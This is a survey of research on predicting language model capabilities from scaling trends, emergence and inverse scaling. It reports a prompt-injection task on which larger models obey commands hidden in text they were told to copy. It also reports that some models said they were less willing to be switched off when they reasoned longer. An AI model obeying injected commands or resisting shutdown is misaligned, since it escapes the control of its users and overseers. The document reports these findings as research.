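Few researchers can afford to train even a series of small models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead collected the standard test scores of 77 public models from 21 families. Three underlying components accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores. Within a family, the main component rose linearly with the logarithm of computing power. Families differed in how much ability they got from the same computing power, so forecasts based on computing power alone are poor when models from different families are pooled.

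The researchers then used weaker models to fit an S-curve that predicts scores on a harder test from the three components, and checked it on stronger models. It worked on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction. When the researchers compared many models closely spaced in ability, an apparent jump turned out to be a steep but smooth rise. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts for these tasks were still accurate.

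They also forecast how GPT-4 would do as an agent, working through tasks over many steps, from the results of weaker models. Unlike OpenAI's forecast, this one used GPT-4's own scores on MMLU, HumanEval and other standard tests, so it went from easy tasks to hard ones for a model that already existed. To forecast a model's performance before training it, someone would first have to forecast those easier scores. The evidence is thin, since the held-out models were GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. But it shows that a varied set of easy tests can support a forecast about a different kind of task, with coding scores contributing much of the prediction.

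### How often the curves work

Each of these studies chose its own tasks, and the choice can flatter a method. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study by Gadre and colleagues and asked on how many of them the score improved smoothly as pretraining loss fell. The answer was 18, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of failure:

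| Kind of failure | What happens to the score as loss improves |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling |
| Noisy | It improves overall, but with a wide scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relationship with loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat and then rises steeply |

Some of these failures may be easier to fix than others. More test questions may reduce noise, and a breakthrough may follow an S-curve that researchers can fit once some models are on the steep part. A trend can also be missing because the models are too similar. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, showed no clear trend in one set of models but did in another that covered a wider range of losses. The 39% figure is therefore specific to these models and tests, and better measurement might raise it. Still, a forecaster who picks a familiar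 benchmark and assumes a smooth curve will often be wrong.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text, on which researchers measure loss, can reverse a conclusion. They compared models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models reached a given CoQA score at a higher loss, so they seemed to improve faster. The C4 models seemed to improve faster when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, though the models and their CoQA scores were the same. Presumably the collections differ in how much code they contain, so a model's loss on code depends more on its training data than on its ability to hold a conversation.

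The details of a test also affect how performance scales. Performance on CommonsenseQA followed a smooth trend in one study but changed direction in another, which gave the models fewer answer choices. A curve that worked for one laboratory's models is therefore only weak evidence that it will work for another's.

### Learning the shape of the curve

The same three researchers and two colleagues later tried to forecast accuracy without a fixed formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), they trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on 9,504 records of how other models' accuracy changed during training. NeuNeu forecasts accuracy for the rest of a new training run from the results of the first 20% and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to individual words of a validation text.

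Over 66 tasks, NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for an S-curve fitted to loss, even though the researchers gave the S-curve the true future losses. NeuNeu also gives a range for each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. In predicting which of two training runs would end with the higher score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the S-curve 63.7%. About 90% of the reduction in error came from using the record of past accuracy with a flexible model, and the rest came from the word-by-word probabilities.

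NeuNeu works on models with up to 12 billion parameters, although those in its training data had at most 1 billion. But it needs a fifth of the large run, far more than the thousandth that OpenAI used. All the tasks were multiple choice, so the result does not extend to written proofs, programs or long calculations.

### Borrowing an expert's solution

On hard reasoning tasks, small models produce almost no correct answers, and their scores can even be misleading. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, drifted downwards during training, while larger models improved. The paper's method, rBridge, measures how well the small model predicts each part of a solution written by a much stronger model, rather than whether it can solve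 the problem itself. The method gives more weight to the parts about which the stronger model was confident, which are meant to be the important steps rather than stylistic choices.

The researchers paired 1-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter models trained on equal amounts of text, and fitted a curve from the small model's rBridge score to the large model's accuracy. Across six tests, including school mathematics, science and coding, the average error on held-out pairs was 1.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when they used the small model's own accuracy. However, they needed results from the large model to fit the curve. The held-out pairs came from the same training runs as the others, so most of them probably lay between points used to fit the curve. Predicting them is much easier than forecasting the first model of a new size.

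Koh and colleagues tested whether a curve fitted on one collection of training text could forecast the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, they forecast 8.2% and the model scored 8.3%. On MATH500, they forecast 3.0% and it scored 3.6%. Both are relevant kinds of task, but the model could hardly do them. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the model scored 9.6%, about what guessing would give. The forecast was 8.2%, and reusing the 10.2% scored by the model trained on the original collection would have been closer. The method can therefore be applied to reasoning tests, but this check does not show that it can forecast when a model will become good at them.

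Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They also run an expert's written solution through the model, but they calculate 80 measures from the model's predictions, such as how often the expert's next word is among the model's top five guesses. The expert can be a person or a model, because the method needs only the text of the solution, not the expert's confidence in each word.

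Their hardest test involved 18 reasoning models and six benchmarks, including olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and graduate-level science. They learned how to combine the measures from four benchmarks and then ranked the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. Loss on ordinary web text gave 0.36 and rBridge 0.33. rBridge's low figure suggests that a measure designed to track similar models through training may not be comparable across model families. But the 18 models already existed, and the test predicted only their order, not how many problems each would solve.

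In another experiment, Patel and colleagues did forecast actual scores, on ten easier multiple-choice tests. They used the early part of one 7-billion-parameter model's training to predict its accuracy after about 18 times as many steps. Their typical error, averaged over the tests, was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from computing power. Their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, so its advantage came largely from avoiding the largest errors. On the six demanding benchmarks, they extrapolated some of their measures smoothly to about four times the computing power but did not convert them into forecast scores. They acknowledge that they have not shown their method can extrapolate accuracy on hard reasoning tasks.

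## Multiple-choice exams and the jumps that better scoring did not remove

The exam benchmark MMLU gives forecasters little to extrapolate from, because small models get about 25% of its four-option questions right, the same as guessing. Here the easy measure is the small models' score, and the hard target is a larger model's score on the same questions. A forecaster who extended the flat trend would have predicted 25% for the larger models too, but they scored far higher. If the choice of metric creates such jumps, as the 2023 paper by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed, a score that gives partial credit should show small models improving on MMLU.

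### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on trillions of tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, gave the copies twelve tests, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss. On each test, the points for all three sizes fell on the same curve, so a small model after long training scored about the same as a large one after short training if both had reached the same loss.

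Scores rose from the start on eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension. On the other four (MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems in English and in Chinese), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. RACE, a reading exam with the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, had no such threshold, so the format alone cannot explain the threshold. Du and colleagues suggest that the four tests are harder, but that does not explain why they share a threshold.

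They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, on which lower is better, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75. A model gets 0.75 on a four-option test by assigning each option a probability of 25%, while a model that always assigns 100% to option A gets 1.5 on average. A model can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. The Brier score fell below 0.75 only after the loss had fallen below 2.2.

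The same argument weakens one of the better pieces of evidence that metrics create jumps, which is that LaMDA's jumps on BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues think the 2023 paper divided those scores by the number of options, which would make the score for random guessing 0.25 with two options and 0.16 with five. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smooth curves mostly show smaller models approaching the guessing score. They inferred the division from one implausibly low score, so their reply is partly conjecture.

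Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This helps forecasters somewhat, because developers can predict loss well and could estimate when a training run will reach a known threshold. But finding the threshold first requires training a model past it. The threshold of 2.2 also does not carry over to other laboratories' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer splits it into tokens.

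### Why the wrong options matter

Schaeffer and his two co-authors from the 2023 paper returned to the problem with new collaborators. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looks for the step in scoring at which a predictable quantity becomes unpredictable. Scoring starts with the probability the model gives to the right option, out of everything it could have written. The tester divides this by the total probability of all the listed options to get the right option's share. The model's answer is the option with the largest share.

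For each question, the researchers measured how closely each version of the score correlated with the computing power used in training. On ARC-Challenge, the harder set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the logarithm of the right option's probability, but only about 40% did when it was the right option's share. Switching from the share to the Brier score made little difference, and switching to accuracy lowered the correlations further.

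The damage comes from the wrong options. In this invented example, the probability of the right option doubles each time the model grows:

| Model | Right option | Wrong options | Share of right option | Brier score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 40% | 0.48 | Right |
| Medium | 4% | 8%, 2%, 2% | 25% | 0.84 | Wrong |
| Large | 8% | 6%, 1%, 1% | 50% | 0.40 | Right |

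The loss on the right option falls by the same amount, 0.69, at each step, so it is easy to extrapolate. The medium model still gets the question wrong, because one tempting wrong option gained probability faster than the right one. The Brier score also gets worse and then better, so a smoother metric does not help. If the right option has more than 50% of the probability, the answer must be right, but below that it depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options.

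Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such swings need not cancel out over thousands of questions, because a shift in probability between two wrong options changes the score only if one of them was close to beating the right one. They suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. The probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow, which gives a forecaster some trend to work with. However, for a given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and the researchers did not test whether such forecasts would work.

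### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

Competition between options explains why scores on single questions are erratic, but not why the average stays flat for so long and then rises sharply. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that the flat average on MMLU hides two opposite trends. They tested 56 public models on its 14,042 questions, ranked the questions by how well the weaker models did on them, and split the ranking into ten equal groups. They scored each answer as −(1 − p)², where p is the right option's share of the probability, so 0 is perfect and −1 is the worst possible score.

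As computing power increased, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again, while scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose. These changes can cancel out in the average until both scores rise together, which produces a jump. For example, if half of a test is easy and half is hard, accuracy at three increasing levels of computing power might be 30%, 42% and 38% on the easy half and 20%, 8% and 12% on the hard half. The average is 25% each time. If the two halves then improve to 60% and 30%, the average jumps to 45%. On MMLU, accuracy began to rise sharply at about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, roughly where scores on the easy questions began their second rise. Wu and Lo also saw the pattern, to varying degrees, on five BIG-Bench tasks, including arithmetic and questions in Persian.

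On individual questions, the share of the probability that a model gives the right answer can rise or fall as models get larger. Pythia is a family of open models that differ in size but were trained on the same text in the same order. One question asks which of four foods comes from cacao seeds. The 70-million-parameter model gave the right answer, chocolate, a share of 37%, the 160-million model gave it 71%, and the 1-billion model gave it 32%. Another question asks how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%. The same three models gave the right answer, 7, shares of 17%, 4% and 8%.

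Wu and Lo think that hard questions contain a distraction that misleads models until they learn to ignore it. Their example is a question about the direction in which heat doesn't flow. Small models favoured an option that would be right without the "doesn't", but they gave another wrong option the same probability, 29%, which this account does not explain. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo draw an analogy, which they did not test, to double descent, a known pattern in which a neural network's error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

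Shared guessing habits may be part of the explanation. One of the "easiest" questions asks how many Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, and the right answer is option A, 90%. The weaker models' average probabilities fell steadily from 44% for A to 9% for D, as they would if the models preferred early letters or large numbers. Because Wu and Lo graded difficulty by the weaker models' own results, some questions may have been rated "easy" because a shared habit led to the right answer, and others "hard" because it led to a wrong one. Accuracy across such questions would also average 25%.

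Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the take-off point:

1. Sort the questions into an easy, a medium and a hard third.
2. Fit one curve to the scores on the easy third and another to those on the hard third, and extend both.
3. Average the two curves, and convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same weaker models.

On MMLU, this method predicted the coming rise, while an ordinary S-curve fitted to accuracy missed it. On arithmetic, the S-curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. Wu and Lo compare the forecasts on graphs, without error figures, and the method's success is sensitive to several choices. The easy curve is a degree-5 polynomial and the hard curve a degree-2 polynomial, and higher degrees forecast badly. On MMLU, the easy curve came out too high and the hard one too low, so their errors partly cancelled. The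 researchers also placed the take-off point by hand after seeing the stronger models' scores, which a real forecaster could not do. When they cut off the MMLU data earlier, at 40% of the computing power, the forecast still rose, but at an intermediate cutoff the degree-5 version failed.

### Bringing the jump forward by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a particular task, gives forecasters another way to get information from models that score at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning moves the jump to weaker models. Scores still stay flat and then climb as pretraining loss falls, but the climb starts at a higher loss, and at a higher loss still when more examples are used.

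They turned this into a forecast by fitting

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

where E is the loss at which scores start to climb, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants. Suppose that α is 1 and that scores start to climb at a loss of 2.2 with 10,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. Extending the line to 10 examples, about as many as a tester might put in a prompt, gives 1.9. That is the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

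Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model that scored at or near chance, then checked it on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. They predicted the starting loss to within 0.1 on all four tests. They then removed the strongest copies from the fit to see how early they could have made the forecast. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could have made it using models trained with about a quarter of the computing power of the first model to beat chance. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, they needed models trained with about half.

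These leads are much shorter than the thousandfold lead in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast. But that forecast left out problems that at least one small model never solved, and Snell and colleagues were trying to forecast performance on that kind of problem. Their method also predicts only when scores will start to rise, not how steeply.

Snell and colleagues made one forecast that they could not check. Meta's LLaMA 2 model with 70 billion parameters solved 0.16% of APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. They predicted that a larger model of the same design would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The loss at 325 billion parameters would be only 0.15 lower than at 70 billion, so an error of 0.1, which they counted as a success on the other tests, would be two-thirds of that difference.

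### Training runs that differ only by chance

Most scaling curves use a single training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small language models at each size. Models of the same size differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The researchers trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

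At many sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that did much better. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A developer who trains one model at each size will usually get close to the most common result and so see a jump. Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer, and the runs still formed two clusters.

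The first successes appeared abruptly in models with three layers, well before most runs succeeded. Anyone who trains enough small models may therefore get an early warning. If 30% of runs succeed at a given size, three runs will all fail 34% of the time, and a developer needs nine runs for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Training a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so for MMLU the researchers started with Alibaba's finished Qwen2.5 models instead. They reset the last layers to random values in 80 different ways, then trained each version further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the half-billion-parameter versions split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25% or more. When the share was above 20%, every half-billion-parameter version scored around 25% or better. Every version of the 1.5-billion-parameter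 model reached that level with a share of only 10%.

This split is mostly about answer format. The failing versions did not produce a valid choice of letter, whereas the models that Du and colleagues tested were already scoring 25% before their scores rose sharply. But the experiment does show a limit to forecasting from loss. The 80 versions' general training losses formed a single smooth cluster, with no sign that their MMLU results would split in two.

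### Why larger models keep rare skills

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why a small model might stay at zero however long it trains. In its simplified theory, a model has room for a limited number of features, meaning pieces of internal machinery that reduce its errors. The model keeps the features with the highest value, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by how much the feature helps with it. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and the features for each help by 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have values of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's first has a value of 0.05. A model with room for four features therefore uses them all for the common task, and a model needs room for at least five to start learning the rare one.

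To test this on language models, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks, one of comparing symbols and one of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. They varied how often the task examples appeared, from about 1,000 per training update to one every ten updates. Larger models could learn tasks that appeared much less often. Models learned less when the same number of examples came in larger batches with longer gaps between them. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often disturbed the part of the network that handled the comparison task, and the model kept learning the task and then losing it, whereas the same kind of updates hardly affected that part of a 1-billion-parameter model.

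If this is what keeps a small model at the floor, a finer metric will reveal little hidden progress, because the model does not accumulate any. It would also help explain why fine-tuning, which makes a rare task common, brings the jump forward. Snell and colleagues could not fully account for that effect. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a skill to the training data may be cheaper than enlarging the model. A forecast based on size alone could then fail because a developer changed the data. The evidence comes from two artificial tasks and fairly small models, and the researchers present their account as one explanation among several.

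### What remains of emergence

Exact-match scoring accounts for much of the jump in arithmetic, but the jump on MMLU remains under continuous metrics, so small models' ordinary scores do not reveal some abilities in advance. The model size at which an ability appears is not fixed, because it also depends on how long the model trains, how often the skill appears in its training data, and luck.

Wei and colleagues' claim that nobody can predict such abilities from smaller models was also too strong, since fine-tuning gave correct forecasts from models that scored at or near chance. But apart from the unchecked APPS forecast, researchers tried these methods only on tests where they already knew a jump had occurred. Neither Snell and colleagues nor Wu and Lo measured how often their methods would predict a jump that never comes, and a safety tester would need to know that before acting on a warning.

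## Tasks on which larger models did worse

On some tasks, smaller models' scores show a clear decline as model size increases, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. As with arithmetic and MMLU, the easy measure is the smaller models' score, and the obvious forecast for a larger model is that the decline will continue. The best-documented examples come from a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) analysed the contest's results.

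### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The organisers offered up to ten third prizes of $5,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and a grand prize of $100,000. An entry needed at least 300 test questions, an argument that the failure mattered, and a graph of how GPT-3 models of different sizes scored. Entrants could have picked questions that GPT-3 happened to get wrong, so the organisers also tried the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind. A test with wrong answers in its key would also show inverse scaling, because better models would match the key less often. Hired workers therefore checked a sample of the answers, and agreed with at least 98% of them on every winning task.

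The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds, and eleven won third prizes. The organisers gave no second or grand prize, largely because the entries did not show convincingly that the failures would have serious consequences in real use. The models in the contest had between 1.6 million and 280 billion parameters and included GPT-2, GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, Meta's OPT and unreleased Anthropic models. Some had extra training to follow instructions.

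These are the eleven winning tasks:

| Task | Right response | Tempting wrong response | Proposed cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Correct the mistake | Strong prior |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quotation a new ending | Recite the usual ending | Strong prior |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Use the normal meaning | Strong prior |
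| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence that contains a command | Obey the command | Strong prior |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument | Reject it, as people often do | Unwanted imitation |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Continue the pattern | Distractor task |
| NeQA | Answer a question containing "not" | Ignore the "not" | Distractor task |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | Round to that many decimal places | Distractor task |
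| Into the Unknown | Choose a fact that helps to explain an event | Choose a fact already given | Distractor task |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome | Spurious few-shot |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation | Copy the answer to the last example | Spurious few-shot |

A strong prior is a preference for familiar text over the instructions in the prompt. In Memo Trap, for example, a model has to give a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Larger models have memorised more text, and they more often choose "fonder" instead.

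Unwanted imitation means reproducing mistakes that people make in the training text. In one Modus Tollens question, the premises are that if John has a pet then he has a dog, and that he has no dog. The model must answer whether it follows that he has no pet. It does, but people often get this kind of argument wrong. The task is flawed because the right answer to every question is "Yes". A small model that always answers "Yes" scores 100% without using any logic, so the score at which the decline starts is weak evidence of logical ability.

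A distractor task is an easier task that resembles the real one. In one NeQA question, the model must choose what a beagle is not a type of, "dog" or "pigeon". A model that has learned to link beagles with dogs but overlooks the "not" wrongly picks "dog".

Few-shot examples are worked examples included in a prompt. McKenzie and colleagues call them spurious if their answers are all correct but also fit a simpler rule that gives the wrong answer to the test question, as in the Hindsight Neglect task.

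### Hindsight neglect, worked through

The prompt starts with ten worked examples about bets. In one, Michael has a 91% chance of losing $900 and a 9% chance of earning $5. He plays and loses $900. The average result is 0.09 × 5 − 0.91 × 900, or a loss of $818.55, so he made the wrong decision and the answer is "N". In another, David has a 70% chance of earning $250 and a 30% chance of losing $5. He plays and earns $250. The average result is a gain of $173.50, so the answer is "Y".

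In the test question that follows, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. On average he would lose $46.70 (0.06 × 5 − 0.94 × 50 = −46.70), so the right answer is "N" even though he came out ahead.

Two rules fit all ten examples, because every good bet in them wins and every bad bet loses. One rule is to work out whether the odds favoured the bet, and the other is to look at whether the person won. The two rules give opposite answers on every test question, so a model that uses the odds will score 100%, one that looks only at the outcome will score 0%, and one that guesses will score about 50%.

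All the model families in the contest started near 50%, and their scores fell below that once training reached about 10²² arithmetic operations. OpenAI found the same decline in its own models. Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. McKenzie and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may not belong to the same series as its predecessors, so something other than scale may have contributed to the jump.

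### How a distractor produces a U-shape

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of Google's PaLM model on the prize tasks. The largest had used nearly five times as much computing power as any model in the original contest. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy fell and then rose as the models got larger, with scores of 46.7%, 20.0%, 44.8% and 88.3% from smallest to largest.

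Wei and colleagues suggest the following explanation:

1. A small model can do neither the real task nor the distractor, so it guesses.
2. A mid-sized model learns the distractor first, because it is easier. It now answers wrongly on purpose-built questions where the two tasks conflict, and its score falls below chance.
3. A large model learns the real task and stops being misled, so its score rises.

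A little arithmetic shows how this can produce PaLM's scores. Suppose a model judges by the outcome on a share d of the questions, judges by the odds on a share t, and guesses on the rest. It gets none of the first group right, all of the second and half of the remainder, so

accuracy = t + (1 − d − t)/2 = 1/2 + (t − d)/2

The shares below are invented to bring the result close to PaLM's actual scores:

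| PaLM model | Judges by outcome (d) | Judges by odds (t) | Guesses | Accuracy by the formula | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 46.7% |
| 8 billion | 60% | 0% | 40% | 20% | 20.0% |
| 62 billion | 50% | 40% | 10% | 45% | 44.8% |
| 540 billion | 10% | 86% | 4% | 88% | 88.3% |

Between the two smallest models, computing power rose about 150-fold and accuracy fell by 26.7 points. A forecaster who had only those two models and assumed the same drop for each further tenfold increase in computing power would have predicted that accuracy would reach zero before the largest model, which scored 88.3%. More models from the range where accuracy was falling would not have helped, because their scores reflect how quickly models learn the distractor. As long as t is zero, those scores contain no information about when models will learn the real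 task.

In the invented example, the 62-billion-parameter model already judges 40% of the bets correctly by their odds. But its score is almost the same as the smallest model's, so a forecaster could easily conclude that both are guessing.

The explanation fits the curves, but Wei and colleagues call it speculative and did not test it. It also gives no way to predict the scale at which performance will start to improve. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version had recovered to 44.8% on this task with about half of Chinchilla's computing power, but DeepMind's models, including Chinchilla, still showed strong inverse scaling.

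### How many of the eleven trends reversed

On PaLM, six of the eleven trends became U-shaped, one (Repetitive Algebra) rose throughout, and four stayed inverse. Ten of the tasks use accuracy as the score:

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Trend, according to Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% | U-shaped |
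| Modus Tollens | 100.0% | 0.0% | 57.7% | 76.0% | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6% | 72.8% | 76.7% | 82.7% | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | 54.6% | 33.5% | 31.0% | 40.2% | U-shaped |
| NeQA | 43.7% | 46.3% | 29.0% | 40.0% | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0% | 39.9% | 44.6% | 90.6% | Rising |
| Redefine | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4% | 49.6% | 36.0% | 36.7% | Inverse |
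| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | Inverse |

Recovery on the six tasks was mostly partial, since the largest model beat the smallest only on Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. The labels are also rough. For example, Prompt Injection is labeled inverse, although its loss, which serves as the task's score, improved from 2.2 to 1.7 at the last step.

McKenzie and colleagues obtained GPT-4's results on five other prize tasks. GPT-4 did well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, and somewhat better than most other large models on Pattern Match Suppression. It scored below both chance and every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap.

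Improvement can also reverse as models get larger. On Prompt Injection, models improved up to about 10²¹ operations, as they learned to copy or capitalise the sentence they were given. Beyond that they got worse, because they began to obey commands inside the sentence, such as one to list the seven dwarves. A forecaster who saw only the smaller models would have predicted further improvement. Instruction training seems to have made the decline worse, since the models with the highest loss had received it.

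### Longer reasoning that lowers accuracy

Since 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them write long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which more reasoning makes the same model less accurate. In their simplest task, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, reads one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or snippets of computer code, and has to say how many fruits you have, which is always two.

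They varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one, they set a budget, with instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". In the other, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

When the prompt contained irrelevant mathematics, the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. With irrelevant code and a set reasoning budget, its accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and it improved on the code version when given a larger budget. DeepSeek's R1 dropped the most, from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest when the prompt contained five mathematical distractions.

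R1's drop appeared only when the model chose its own length. That weakens the case that long reasoning caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write for longer. The study's logic puzzle results have the same weakness. Longer answers were less accurate when models chose their own length, but results were mixed when the researchers set the budget, and Opus 4 improved, declined and then recovered. Opus 4's losses on the counting task are better evidence that long reasoning causes errors, since they appeared when the researchers set the budget.

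A variation on the counting task seems to involve something much like the distractor mechanism. The researchers described a room of people in terms of the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, and then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the puzzle and tried to solve it. o3 did better when the researchers added more irrelevant statements, apparently because these made the puzzle harder to recognise.

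The amount of reasoning can also affect results on safety tests. Claude Sonnet 4 said it was willing to be switched off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with much more. For o3 the figure rose from 72% to 76%, and most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends. A tester who allows only short reasoning may therefore misjudge how some models will answer when they reason at length.

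These failures are limited to certain kinds of tasks. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests as the reasoning got longer, and longer reasoning did little harm on the prize tasks. Gema and colleagues wrote their tasks to find failures, so the results do not show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

### Wordy answers and picture questions

Two studies from 2026 looked for inverse scaling in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 open models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, including GSM8K and CommonsenseQA. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters beat models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 points.

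Hakim suspected that the larger models made errors because they wrote long answers. To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small and four larger models again, limiting answers to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading questions. The larger models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to about 66.5%, while the small models' fell from 84.4% to about 81.3%. The larger models overtook the small ones on GSM8K and on the science questions from MMLU.

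However, Hakim chose the problems because small models did better on them, and part of that advantage must have been luck. With any change of prompt, the luck could even out, which would raise the larger models' scores and lower the small ones'. Because larger models are better on most problems, this could even put them ahead. Hakim tried only the original prompt and two that set a word limit. A reworded prompt without a limit would have shown how much of the gain came from brevity. The two reversals also rest on just 24 problems. All the models in the second test come from older families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and were not prompted to reason step by step.

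In *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues gave 29,386 questions about images to 19 open models from four families. The models had up to 241 billion parameters and ran with long reasoning switched off. Within each family, they compared every pair of models on every category of question. They subtracted the number of questions only the larger model got right from the number only the smaller one got right. They counted a difference of five or more as a case of inverse scaling if the category had at least 20 questions.

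The researchers found that the larger model did worse in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The strongest case was a 150-question jigsaw task, on which Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 84% with 4 billion parameters and 60% with 30 billion. "Larger" is debatable here, since the 30-billion model uses only 3 billion of its parameters at a time. But 193 cases remained after the researchers removed all models that work this way.

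Most of these cases are local dips. In the three families with more than two sizes, the smallest model beat the largest by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Of the curves that contained at least one case, 87% changed direction instead of falling steadily.

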